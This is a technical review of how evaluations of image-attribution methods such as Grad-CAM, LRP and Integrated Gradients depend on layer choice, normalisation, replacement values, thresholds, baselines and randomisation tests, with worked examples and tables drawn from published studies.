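Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) examined how much of the difference in scores between attribution methods comes from the layer at which each is applied, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*. They arranged four photographs of different classes in a two-by-two grid, using only photographs the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls in the cell of the explained class, so a uniform map scores 0.25. They scored every method at the input, a middle layer and the final convolutional layer of VGG-11 and ResNet-18.

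Much of Grad-CAM's apparent lead over Integrated Gradients comes from applying the two methods at different layers. People usually apply Grad-CAM at the final convolutional layer, so it explains only the top of the network, which is an easier task. They usually apply Integrated Gradients at the input, where its positive attributions were almost as likely to fall outside the correct cell as inside it. At the final layer, Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input localised about as well as Grad-CAM, and at early layers Grad-CAM did very badly.

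On VGG-11, smoothing an Integrated Gradients map at the input with a kernel 257 pixels wide made it localise better than Grad-CAM at the final layer. Smoothing also helped Gradient×Input on VGG-11, but not on ResNet-18 or on a version of VGG-11 with batch normalisation. Rao and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation scrambles the signs of the contributions, so that smoothing no longer separates positive from negative evidence.

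A stricter version of the grid gives each cell its own classifier, so the other cells cannot influence the result. Grad-CAM averages gradients over the whole grid, so when the same class was placed in two opposite corners, it highlighted both, although only one could have affected the output. Gradient-based methods were almost perfect on this test even at the input, where they had done badly on the ordinary grid. The ranking of methods therefore depends on the test as well as the layer.

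*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) extended an earlier study to include LRP and larger networks. With z+ in most convolutional layers, LRP localised well at all three depths. The researchers point out that their score ignores negative attribution, which suits a rule that favours positive contributions. When they replaced z+ with LRP-γ and varied γ from 0 to 0.25, localisation depended strongly on γ, so LRP's lead over the other methods depends on the rule and its settings.

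### Signs and normalisation

How a study treats negative relevance can reverse a localisation ranking, as the example with contributions of +6, +3 and −5 showed, and can also change faithfulness scores. Zimmermann and Loho scored DeconvNet on ResNet-18 with signed relevance and with absolute values. Its Pointing Game score was 0.666 each time, but its Selectivity, a faithfulness score for which lower is better, was 3.93 with signs and 5.47 with absolute values. Integrated Gradients had a Selectivity of 5.27 on the same network, so DeconvNet looks clearly better with signs and slightly worse with absolute values.

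In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) treat the signs of attributions and the choice of output to explain as confounders. They train a network to predict a chosen class whenever an image contains a trigger pattern, so they know which pixels caused the prediction. They then replace the pixels that a map ranks highest with those from the clean image and check whether the prediction recovers. This gives a firmer basis for choosing between signed and absolute maps than looking at heatmaps. But they leave out LRP because it violates axioms such as implementation invariance, so their recommended settings may not apply to it.

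Normalisation can matter as much as signs. Suppose a map contains the relevances 6, 3, 0 and −5, and a test selects every pixel with a normalised value above 0.3.

| Normalisation | Normalised map | Selected pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale from minimum to maximum | 1, 0.73, 0.45, 0 | first, second, third |
| Absolute values, divided by the largest | 1, 0.5, 0, 0.83 | first, second, fourth |
| Drop negative values, divide by the largest | 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | first, second |

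The first method selects a pixel with no relevance, and the second selects one that counts against the class. *Quantus* and similar toolkits can apply such steps automatically, so two studies may score different maps even if they use the same propagation rule.

### Replacement values in faithfulness tests

Let $f$ be the network's output for the explained class and $n$ the number of pixels. Let $x^{(k)}$ be the image after the tester has replaced its $k$ most relevant pixels, and let $\tilde{x}^{(k)}$ be an image made entirely of replacement values except for those $k$ pixels. Up to differences in scaling, three common faithfulness scores are

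$$\text{Pixel Flipping} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \left[ f(x) - f(x^{(k)}) \right]$$

$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f(x^{(k)}), \qquad \text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f(\tilde{x}^{(k)})$$

Higher scores are better for Pixel Flipping and Insertion, and lower scores are better for Deletion. If Pixel Flipping continues until no original pixels are left ($m = n$), it ranks maps exactly as Deletion does. Many studies stop earlier, and the stopping point can change the ranking. In Zimmermann and Loho's VGG-16 table, Integrated Gradients scores higher than LRP-γ at layer 0 (0.262 versus 0.218) if the test stops after 5% of the pixels, but lower (1.851 versus 1.918) if it stops after 20%.

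All three scores also need a replacement value. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) computed Deletion for more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They varied only the replacement, with options including a single value (such as zero or the mean), random noise, and shuffled or locally averaged pixels. The ranking of the methods changed considerably and was similarly unstable for a vision transformer.

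The problem provably exists even for a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. Replacing pixel $i$ with the value $r$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - r)$, so the best Deletion score comes from removing pixels in descending order of this quantity. If $r = 0$, the quantity becomes $w_i x_i$, and Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients are optimal. Occlusion and RISE are also optimal in this case. Occlusion covers parts of the image and measures the drop in output, and RISE does something similar with random masks.

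If the tester instead adds uniform random noise to a pixel, the expected change depends only on the pixel's weight, so the optimal ranking no longer depends on the pixel values. Picard and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are then optimal. But with noise between 0 and 1, as they specify, the formula above puts the most negative weights first, the reverse of the gradient's order.

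As an example, take a model with weights 2 and 1, no bias, and pixel values 0.5 and 0.9.

| Replacement | Drop from pixel 1 | Drop from pixel 2 | Best pixel to remove first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.0 | 0.9 | pixel 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | pixel 2 |
| Add noise with mean 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | pixel 2 |

For a linear model, Integrated Gradients with reference value $r$ assigns $w_i(x_i - r)$ to each pixel. A Deletion test that uses the same $r$ as its replacement value would therefore give it the best possible score. LRP-0 has the same advantage when $r = 0$, because it equals Gradient×Input for a linear model. LRP-z+ ranks the positive contributions correctly but assigns zero relevance to all the negative ones, so the test may remove those pixels in the wrong order.

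Insertion rankings were much more stable across the 11 replacements that Picard and colleagues tried, but they do not consider Insertion more reliable. It starts from an image made up only of replacement values, and about 80% of the score comes from images far from the network's normal inputs. They measured this distance by comparing each image's internal features in the network with those of the nearest normal image. For Deletion, about 80% of the score comes from images that are still fairly close to normal by this measure. Insertion may therefore give higher scores to maps that quickly make the image look normal again.

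None of the usual replacement values removed information well without making the image abnormal. The network confidently predicted a class for most images made entirely of these values. Picard and colleagues propose generating a replacement image that produces zero activation in the network's second-to-last layer. This improves the trade-off between removing information and keeping the image normal, but the replacement differs between networks, so their scores are harder to compare.

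Another response is to use more than one replacement. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the Deletion score from the Insertion score and reports results for two kinds of perturbation. Readers can then see whether a method still leads when the perturbation changes, though not which perturbation is right.

### Thresholds

Some localisation scores turn the map into a mask before comparing it with the object's mask. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one.

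The threshold can reverse a ranking of pooling rules. In the example window with rows (4, 3) and (2, 1), suppose the object covers the left column and the tester divides each map by its largest value. At a threshold of 0.3, proportional sharing selects three positions, for an IoU of 0.67. At 0.7, it selects only the top row, for an IoU of 0.33. Winner-take-all and equal sharing score 0.5 at both thresholds, so proportional sharing ranks first at 0.3 and last at 0.7.

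*Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) measured the effect on 500 images of skin lesions. The network was a ResNet-18 trained to recognise melanoma, and the masks outlined the lesions. The seven methods included LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's predictions for altered copies of the image, and XRAI, which combines Integrated Gradients values over image regions. The last column gives the area under the IoU curve for thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95.

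| Method | IoU at 0.3 | IoU at 0.5 | IoU at 0.7 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.061 |

LIME ranks fourth at 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7. Its score does not change, presumably because LIME gives whole regions the same value, so its mask stays the same while the other methods' masks shrink.

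The paper's claim that the threshold can alter rankings by more than 200 percentage points is misleading. The figure comes from comparing the area for Integrated Gradients with its IoU at single thresholds. The area is 33% lower than the IoU at 0.3 and 203% higher than the IoU at 0.7, but Integrated Gradients is last at all three thresholds, so its rank does not change. Part of the difference is also an artefact of the thresholds spanning a range of 0.9, which makes the area 10% lower than the IoU even when the IoU is constant. This is exactly the difference Aksoy reports for LIME.

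Using the area avoids picking one threshold, but it weights all thresholds equally and depends on the normalisation. The study covers only one dataset and one network, and it tests no LRP rule. It is good evidence that the choice of threshold can change how methods rank, but the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

*Unpacking the Evaluators* (Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia, 2026) ranked four ways of marking the object (filled region, boundary, box and point) by how well they matched the maps of four attribution methods, once using scores that apply a threshold and once using scores that use the continuous map. Kendall's τ between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, was 0.67 for simple synthetic images but −0.17 for chest scans, where the best-matching annotation changed for three of the four methods. Because the study ranked annotations rather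 than attribution methods, it is only indirect evidence that a threshold can reorder the methods.

The threshold also affected some metrics more than others. Scores based on distances between the map and the object changed most, while IoU and the share of relevance on the object changed moderately. The Pointing Game hardly changed, since it uses only the map's highest value.

### Defaults and metric settings

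Settings often come from software, as with the max-pooling defaults described earlier. Even a minor-looking setting can affect a comparison between propagation rules. For Maximum Sensitivity, *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of attribution methods for document-reading models, draws 10 random perturbations per input, whereas Zimmermann and Loho draw 25. Suppose a winner-take-all map jumps sharply in 2% of perturbations. The chance of drawing at least one jump would be 18% with 10 draws and 40% with 25. A rule without such jumps would score much the same either way, so the number of draws affects the gap between the two rules.

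An attribution method's rank can change considerably with the choice of metric, even within one category. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduces LATEC, a benchmark of 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics. On images, LRP ranks first on Sufficiency, which checks whether inputs with similar maps get the same prediction, but between 11th and 16th on the other ten faithfulness metrics. Among the robustness metrics, it ranks sixth on the local Lipschitz estimate and Maximum Sensitivity but 15th on three others. Two studies that each use one metric per category could therefore rank LRP very differently.

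Klein and colleagues used the label "LRP" for several rules. They applied the γ and ε rules to convolutional networks and a different rule to transformers, and their ranks combine results from both architectures. They found that LRP's ranks differed noticeably between the two.

### Why averaging ranks does not solve the problem

Many studies combine several metrics into one average rank. LRP's average rank for faithfulness on LATEC's images is about 12.5, which hides its first place on Sufficiency. Klein and colleagues therefore report the spread of the ranks as well as their mean and median, and recommend looking at the individual metrics.

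An average also counts similar metrics more than once. On LATEC's three-dimensional scans, three of the faithfulness metrics produce the same ranking of all 17 methods, so an average counts that ranking three times. The ranking also largely follows the order in which the table lists the methods, which suggests that many of the scores were tied and the software broke the ties by position.

Ranks can also turn noise into apparent differences. On one of its tasks, *DocXEval* found no statistically significant differences between most methods on two faithfulness metrics, Monotonicity and Infidelity. Ranking the methods by either metric would still put one first and another last.

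A method's average rank depends on which other methods a study includes. Suppose rule A beats rule B on one metric and B beats A on another, so both have an average rank of 1.5. Then add a rule C that comes between A and B on the first metric and last on the second. A's average stays at 1.5, but B's becomes 2. A now has the better average rank, although neither rule's scores have changed. Studies that include many variants of LRP are especially prone to this effect.

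More fundamentally, the metrics measure different properties. When their ranks are averaged, a good robustness rank can offset a poor faithfulness rank, so the average can mislead someone who needs a faithful attribution map.

### Reporting and a protocol for testing one rule

Two recent proposals would make studies easier to compare. Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for papers that use attribution maps, based on five choices that define a method: what a missing feature means, the reference input, the path from the reference to the image, the kind of perturbation, and the conservation rule. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) offers a similar template for metrics, where researchers report a metric's assumptions, its known failures, and ways a method could get a high score without being better. They also explain which property they prioritise when metrics disagree.

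Neither proposal by itself isolates the effect of a propagation rule. For that, an experiment could proceed as follows:

1. Use one trained network, the same photographs and the same output, such as the logit of the predicted class. Report whether you merged the normalisation layers.
2. Change the rule for one type of layer only. List the rules for all the other layers, including max pooling, with their parameters and the software version.
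3. Read all maps at the same layer, preferably the input. If you tune the layer or a parameter, give each rule the same number of options and tune on separate photographs.
4. Save the raw signed maps. Combine colour channels, treat negative values and normalise in the same way for each rule, and repeat the scoring with at least one other treatment.
5. Run faithfulness tests with at least two replacement values. Report the number of pixels removed per step and the point at which the test stops.
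6. For scores that need a mask, report the results over a range of thresholds.
7. For robustness scores, apply identical perturbations to both rules. Report their size and number.
8. Report each metric separately, with the average difference per photograph and a confidence interval. Include an uninformative map scored on the same photographs.

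## Comparison with random, image and mask baselines

A localisation score of 0.6 could mean that an attribution map highlights the object, or only that the object fills 60% of the photograph. To tell the two apart, researchers score an uninformative baseline, such as random noise, on the same photographs and count only the method's improvement over that baseline.

### Six baselines

- Random noise gives each pixel an independent random value. It shows how high a score is when relevance has nothing to do with position.
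- A constant map gives every pixel the same value. It exposes scores that reward a map for never changing.
- A centre map marks the middle of the image. It catches localisation scores that are high only because objects tend to be near the middle.
- The image itself, used as a map, catches methods that mostly copy the input. This is a risk for LRP because most of its rules multiply by the input in the last step.
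- An edge detector marks abrupt changes in brightness. It catches maps that merely trace outlines, which can look convincing because people recognise the object in them.
- The object mask marks exactly the annotated object. It gets a perfect localisation score without the model, and its other scores show how they treat a map that simply covers the object.

The centre map is a common control for the Pointing Game, and it is much harder to beat than noise. If a square object is half as wide as a square image and lies entirely inside the frame, it always contains the centre, so the centre map scores 1 while noise scores 0.25. If the object is 0.3 times as wide and placed at random within the frame, the centre map scores 0.18 and noise 0.09. The gap widens further when photographers centre their subjects. A centre map could also have shown whether centred objects explain the conflicting ImageNet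 and Pascal VOC results that Pahde and colleagues got for Excitation Backprop on EfficientNet-B0.

### No baseline suits every score

The table shows three scores for an image in which the object covers 30% of the pixels.

| Baseline | Mass accuracy | Gini sparseness | Change in the map under a tiny perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, drawn again for every map | 0.30 | 0.33 | large |
| Noise, drawn once and kept | 0.30 | 0.33 | none |
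| Constant map | 0.30 | 0 | none |
| Single pixel at the centre | 0 or 1 | almost 1 | none |
| Object mask | 1 | 0.70 | none |
| The image itself | varies | varies | equal to the perturbation |

Noise that is redrawn for each explanation is a very weak baseline for robustness because independent draws are unrelated, so any method that computes its map deterministically will usually beat it. No method can beat a constant map on robustness, since that map never changes. On complexity, uniform noise is again easy to beat, while a map that highlights a single pixel is practically unbeatable.

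The Gini index of a random baseline depends on the noise distribution. It is 1/3 for uniform noise and 0.41 for the absolute values of Gaussian noise, so a map with a Gini index of 0.4 scores above the uniform baseline but below the Gaussian one.

A more basic problem with complexity scores is that shuffling a map's pixels leaves its entropy and Gini index unchanged, even though the shuffled map no longer shows which parts of the image mattered. A better complexity score than noise therefore shows only that a map is more concentrated, not that it is informative.

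### Skill scores

A skill score expresses a method's result as a fraction of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score. The idea comes from weather forecasting, where it measures how much a forecast improves on a reference forecast. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, applied it to attribution maps. If $q$ is the method's score, $q_r$ the score of the random map and $q^*$ the perfect score, the skill is

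$$S = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{q}{q_r} & \text{if } q^* = 0 \\[2ex] \dfrac{q - q_r}{1 - q_r} & \text{if } q^* = 1 \end{cases}$$

A skill of 0 means the method scored the same as the random map, a negative value means it scored worse, and 1 means a perfect score.

The VGG-16 results of Gibaru and Nyiri show how this changes the picture. Here $q_r$ is the random map's localisation score of 0.577.

| Rule | Relevance on the animal | Skill |
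|---|---|---|
| LRPN with weights 2, −1 | 0.855 | 0.66 |
| LRP-z+ | 0.816 | 0.57 |
| LRP-0 | 0.736 | 0.38 |
| SRP | 0.642 | 0.15 |

The raw scores suggest that SRP is about three quarters as good as the best rule, but its skill is less than a quarter as high. (The text of the paper is harsher and says that SRP localises no better than the animal's share of the area, which does not match the paper's own table.)

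Rescaling an average score in this way cannot change the order of the rules, because the same $q_r$ applies to all of them. Computing the skill for each photograph and then averaging can change the order. Suppose the object covers 20% of one photograph and 80% of another. Rule A has mass accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8, and rule B has 0.4 and 0.9. A has the better average score, 0.70 against 0.65. But A's skills are 0.5 and 0, while B's are 0.25 and 0.5, so B has the better average skill. Averaging skills gives more weight to photographs with large objects, where the baseline is closer to the maximum score. A paper that reports skill scores should therefore state whether it averaged before or after rescaling.

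### The climate study

Bommer and colleagues asked which attribution method suits a network that assigns maps of annual mean temperature to decades. The maps have a grid of 144 by 95 points and come from 40 runs of a climate model, each covering 1920 to 2080.

Two networks were trained, a multilayer perceptron and a small convolutional network. The perceptron has only fully connected layers and takes the input grid as a flat list of numbers. The convolutional network has one convolutional layer, a two-by-two max-pooling layer, and a fully connected layer. Their test accuracies were about 67% and 71%, respectively.

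The methods included several versions of LRP:

- LRP-αβ with α = 1 and β = 0, in other words LRP-z+.
- "LRP-z", which the main text describes as counting contributions of both signs and as equivalent to Gradient×Input. That makes it LRP-0, although the appendix prints a different formula under this name, meant for inputs with a known minimum and maximum.
- A composite of the ε rule, the γ rule and a special input rule, used only for the convolutional network. The appendix appears to have swapped the formulas for the ε and γ rules.

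The other methods were the plain gradient, Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP (which approximates Shapley values with a backward pass), and three methods that average gradients. Of these three, SmoothGrad adds noise to the input, NoiseGrad adds it to the weights, and FusionGrad does both. The paper does not state how LRP passed relevance back through the max-pooling layer.

The researchers drew the random map's value at each grid point from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. They drew a new map each time a metric required another explanation, except for the randomisation metrics. Those metrics give better scores to maps that change, so the researchers kept the random map fixed to give it the worst possible score. A fixed map has a correlation of 1 with itself, so the skill for these metrics is 1 minus the method's correlation.

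They used two metrics for each of five properties and averaged the skill over 50 inputs for most of them.

#### Robustness

On the multilayer perceptron, every method had a skill between 0.85 and 0.93. These values look high and nearly equal largely because the baseline is weak. A skill of 0.85 means the method's score is 15% of the random map's, and 0.93 means 7%, so if two methods are at opposite ends of this range on the same metric, one changes about twice as much as the other. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were not significantly more robust than the simpler methods they build on.

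The skills varied far more on the convolutional network. The LRP composite was the most robust method there, while LRP-αβ and DeepSHAP were less robust than the other methods that use the input values.

#### Faithfulness

ROAD replaces the most relevant 1% to 50% of grid points with values interpolated from their neighbours and measures how often the prediction stays the same. Faithfulness Correlation removes random sets of points and correlates their total relevance with the change in the output. On the multilayer perceptron, Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients and LRP-0 had the highest skill, up to 0.6, while LRP-αβ reached at most 0.42. The plain gradient and its averaged versions had positive skill on ROAD but some negative values on Faithfulness Correlation. LRP-αβ also scored lower on the convolutional network, as did the composite, whose greater robustness came with lower faithfulness.

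#### Complexity

The skills were much lower for entropy than for Gini sparseness, which reached 0.47. Bommer and colleagues attribute the low entropy skills to the noisiness of climate data, but the formula alone could account for much of the gap. Take a map that spreads its relevance evenly over 10% of the 13,680 grid points and gives the rest nothing:

1. Its Gini index is 0.9 and that of uniform noise is 0.333, so its sparseness skill is (0.9 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.85.
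2. Its entropy is ln 1,368 = 7.22 and that of uniform noise is 9.33, so its entropy skill is 1 − 7.22 / 9.33 = 0.23.

The same map thus has a skill score of 0.85 on one complexity metric and 0.23 on the other, entropy. To reach 0.85 on entropy, its relevance would have to be concentrated on about four grid points. Skill scores put different metrics on a common scale from baseline to perfect, but intermediate scores are not comparable between metrics.

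#### Localisation

The region of interest was a part of the North Atlantic that cools while the rest of the planet warms. Earlier work had identified it as important for the prediction. All skill scores were low, reaching at most 0.33 in the comparison of the two networks. Bommer and colleagues suspect that they chose the wrong size or location for the region.

Another explanation is the metric in that comparison, Top-K, which takes the most relevant 10% of the grid points, here 1,368, and reports the share that lies in the region. The region contains only about 590 points, so even a map that ranked all of them first would score 0.43. Since the random map scores about 0.04, the highest possible skill is about 0.40, and judging a map's skill against an unreachable perfect score is misleading. The best map's skill of 0.33 is roughly four fifths of the possible maximum, so at least that map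 seems to have located the region quite well.

LRP-αβ localised best on the multilayer perceptron but second worst on the convolutional network, where the composite was last and FusionGrad first.

#### Randomisation

Skill scores ranged from 0.1 to 0.58 when the researchers explained a different class, and from 0.58 to 0.99 when they altered the network's weights. Gradient methods that leave out the input values did best on the weight test. On the multilayer perceptron, LRP-αβ did worst on both tests.

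#### Did the pooling layer matter?

Faithfulness and randomisation followed a similar pattern in both networks, whereas robustness, complexity and localisation depended on the network. Bommer and colleagues attribute the differences to what the networks learned, since the convolutional network responds to clusters of neighbouring points and the perceptron's relevance can change from one point to the next. They do not attribute the less uniform robustness results to max-pooling, although only one of the networks has a max-pooling layer and a map can change abruptly when a different input becomes the maximum in a pooling window.

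Their experiment could not have isolated the effect of pooling, because the two networks also differ in their convolutional layer, connections and trained weights.

### Noise, image and mask on VGG-16

Zimmermann and Loho scored three baselines on the 566 photographs they used to compare pooling rules. The table lists these baselines alongside some of the methods. The SplitLRP row shows the winner-take-all version at layer 26. Lower Selectivity scores are better.

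| Map | Pointing Game | Pixel Flipping, 5% | Pixel Flipping, 20% | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.458 | 0.203 | 1.585 | 3.57 |
| Image itself | 0.572 | 0.061 | 0.619 | 8.77 |
| Object mask | 1.000 | 0.091 | 1.054 | 6.01 |
| LRP-γ, layer 0 | 0.680 | 0.218 | 1.918 | 3.19 |
| LRP-γ, layer 14 | 0.611 | 0.279 | 2.255 | 3.59 |
| LayerCAM, layer 14 | 0.798 | 0.317 | 2.474 | 2.79 |
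| SplitLRP, layer 26 | 0.871 | 0.151 | 1.473 | 5.17 |
| Occlusion | 0.716 | 0.130 | 1.217 | 5.21 |

On the Pointing Game, the image baseline locates the object in about 324 photographs and LRP-γ at layer 14 in about 346. The image is clearly a fairer baseline for this score than noise, which makes the improvement from LRP-γ look like 87 photographs instead of 22.

The noise score is slightly uncertain. Noise hits the object with a probability equal to the object's share of the image area. That share averages about 0.425 here, judging by the noise map's Attribution Localisation score. With 566 photographs, the measured 0.458 is within sampling error of 0.425, as is the 0.440 from the same photographs in the ResNet-18 experiment. Researchers can avoid this error by using the average area directly.

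The image baseline's Attribution Localisation score of −1.699 cannot be used as a control, because the metric measures a share of positive relevance, which cannot be negative. The score is probably negative because the network's input has both positive and negative values after normalisation and the calculation kept their signs.

#### Why noise does well on Pixel Flipping

Random noise beats 10 of the 33 method configurations on Pixel Flipping at 20%, and 20 of them on Selectivity. A map that scores below noise is not necessarily worthless. Occlusion scores far below noise, even though its map comes directly from the network's behaviour.

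When the test follows the object mask, it probably replaces only object pixels in most photographs, because the objects cover more than 40% of the area on average. This lowers the logit less than replacing random pixels from all over the photograph. A plausible reason is that random replacement scatters isolated dots of average colour across the image, which damages fine detail everywhere and looks unlike anything in the training data, whereas a map with large smooth regions removes a connected patch and leaves the rest intact. The image itself, whose extreme values often form connected areas such as a bright sky, scores lowest of the three baselines.

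Part of every Pixel Flipping score therefore reflects the pattern of the removed pixels rather than their importance, which puts coarse maps from late layers at a disadvantage. Subtracting the noise score doesn't fully correct for this. A fairer control for SplitLRP at layer 26 would be noise on a 14 by 14 grid, enlarged to the size of the photograph the same way the map is. Nobody has reported that control for these photographs, so this explanation remains untested.

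A score that compares two opposite removal orders, such as the ABPC of Gibaru and Nyiri, is less affected by the problem. When the attribution is noise, both orders are random and do the same damage on average, so the expected score is zero. Gibaru and Nyiri measured −0.001.

Comparing scores with a noise baseline changes the relative gaps between methods, even though the baseline is an imperfect control. LRP-γ at layer 0 has 78% of LayerCAM's raw Pixel Flipping score, but its margin over noise is only 37% as large as LayerCAM's.

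#### SplitLRP on ResNet-18

The abstract of *Hidden Monotonicity* states that SplitCAM and SplitLRP improve on the state of the art on both VGG-16 and ResNet-18. The baseline scores cast doubt on this for SplitLRP on ResNet-18. Its two reported versions score 0.587 and 0.567 on the Pointing Game, about the same as the image baseline (0.572). On Pixel Flipping they score 0.697 and 0.686, well below the noise baseline (1.067). Both versions stop at early layers, so coarse late-layer maps cannot explain these scores. LRP-γ, read at the first layer of the same network, scores 0.852 on the Pointing Game and 1.737 on Pixel Flipping.

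### Edge detectors on images with known evidence

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) uses synthetic images, as CLEVR-XAI does, so the pixels related to the class are known in advance. It includes one linear and three non-linear classification tasks. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and combines background noise with a Tetris shape, made of four squares, that depends on the class.

Popular attribution methods often failed to beat random baselines and edge detectors by a significant margin on these tasks. The attribution methods assigned importance to pixels that have no statistical relationship to the class. An edge detector does not use the network, so merely matching its score does not show that a method's map contains anything beyond the outlines in the image.

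However, the benchmark's ground truth is based on the data, and a pixel that is unrelated to the class can still be useful to a network. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes the benchmark as designed for such pixels, called suppressor variables. Suppose one input contains a signal of 3 plus a disturbance of 2, and a second input contains only the disturbance. The network can recover the signal by subtracting the second input, 2, from the first, 5.

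LRP-0 gives the map (5, −2). The benchmark would count the −2 as an error because the disturbance alone contains no information about the class. But setting the second input to zero raises the output from 3 to 5, so the network uses that input, and an accurate explanation of the network should include it.

The propagation rule affects the score. LRP-z+ drops the negative contribution and gives (3, 0), a perfect score on the benchmark. If the disturbance is −2 instead, the inputs are 1 and −2, both contributions are positive, and LRP-z+ gives (1, 2), with most of the relevance on the suppressor. A poor score on such a benchmark can therefore mean either that a map misrepresents the network or that it correctly shows something the benchmark does not count as evidence. The comparison with edge detectors is still a useful warning to anyone who uses a map to learn about the subject matter, such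 as which part of a scan is related to a disease.

### Irrelevant inputs as a baseline

In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) built the control into the data instead of scoring a separate map. They trained small convolutional networks and transformers on logical formulas made of AND, OR and XOR gates. Each example also contained inputs that never affect the correct answer. These served as the baseline, like the noise patch in Kim and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, and any input needed for the answer should score higher.

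Two of their measures compare each input with the highest-scoring irrelevant input in the same example:

- NIB is the share of examples in which at least one needed input scores below that level.
- GIB is the share of all class-relevant inputs that score below it.

The distinction between NIB and GIB matters because some information is redundant. If an AND gate receives two false inputs, either one is enough to make the output false. NIB requires only a sufficient set of inputs to score above the baseline, while GIB counts every relevant input.

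The table shows averages for networks that had reached 100% accuracy, with both classes weighted equally. Lower is better.

| Method | NIB | GIB |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 26% | 22% |
| DeepLIFT | 32% | 26% |
| LRP (general version) | 46% | 39% |
| Grad-CAM | 46% | 39% |
| LRP (worst transformer version) | 53% | 44% |

None of the 14 methods consistently ranked the needed inputs above the irrelevant ones, and results were particularly poor for XOR gates. This was true even with the most favourable treatment of negative scores for each method, which for the general version of LRP meant setting them to zero.

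These error rates should also be compared with chance. If an example has two needed and two irrelevant inputs, random scores rank at least one needed input below an irrelevant one 83% of the time. The chance level varies with the formula, and redundancy lowers it. The methods are probably well above chance but far from reliable.

As Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge, a network with perfect accuracy may still respond slightly to an irrelevant input, as long as the predicted class stays the same. A small score for such an input can therefore be accurate. Ranking an irrelevant input above a needed one is harder to justify. The experiment also shows that zero is not a safe threshold for "unimportant", because many methods gave irrelevant inputs scores that were above zero or varied strongly.

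### What beating a baseline does not prove

A method that scores higher than noise may still score no better than the centre map or an edge detector. The relevant baseline is the uninformative map that scores highest on the metric used, and it should resemble the method's map in every respect except its connection to the model. One candidate is the method's map for a different photograph. It has a similar resolution, concentration and centre bias, so a higher score for the correct map must come from the match between map and photograph.

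An explanation can match an object's location without reflecting the network's reasoning. On most photographs, an object detector unrelated to the network could come close to the object mask's perfect localisation score. The αβ rules tend to highlight objects of every class, so they also beat noise easily when a photograph contains only one object.

The highest values in an attribution map do not necessarily mark the evidence. Schwenke and Atzmueller masked every input that scored no higher than the highest-scoring irrelevant input, then trained a new network on the rest. With the general version of LRP, the new network's accuracy was on average 32 percentage points higher than was logically possible from the remaining inputs alone, and still 11 points higher after allowing for informed guesses. The network must have classified partly by which inputs were missing. Some of the map's information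 about the class was therefore in the pattern of low scores, which a person looking only for high values would miss.

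## Tests of dependence on the model and the class

An attribution map that outlines objects well can score better than random noise even if it would look the same for another class or another network. Researchers detect such maps with randomisation scores, which measure how much a map changes when they randomise the network's weights or explain a different class. Several propagation rules produce nearly the same map after either change, mainly because they discard negative signals during the backward pass.

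### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced the weight test. Its best-known version works from the top of the network down:

1. Compute the map on the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random values and compute the map again.
3. Do the same for the next layer down, and continue until no trained weights remain.
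4. At each step, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

They also randomised single layers while leaving the others trained. In a related test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise its images, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

The tests used three measures of similarity, all of which equal 1 for identical maps. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the pixels when ranked by their signed or absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the average, spread and pattern of the values in small patches. HOG similarity compares the directions of the edges in the two maps.

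The gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed clearly when the weights did. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed the same however many layers were randomized. Part of this result came from a bug in the code, which Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) confirmed in *When Explanations Lie*. The bug kept these maps identical even after the early layers had changed. In their own experiments, the Guided Backpropagation map still did not change when the last layer was randomized.

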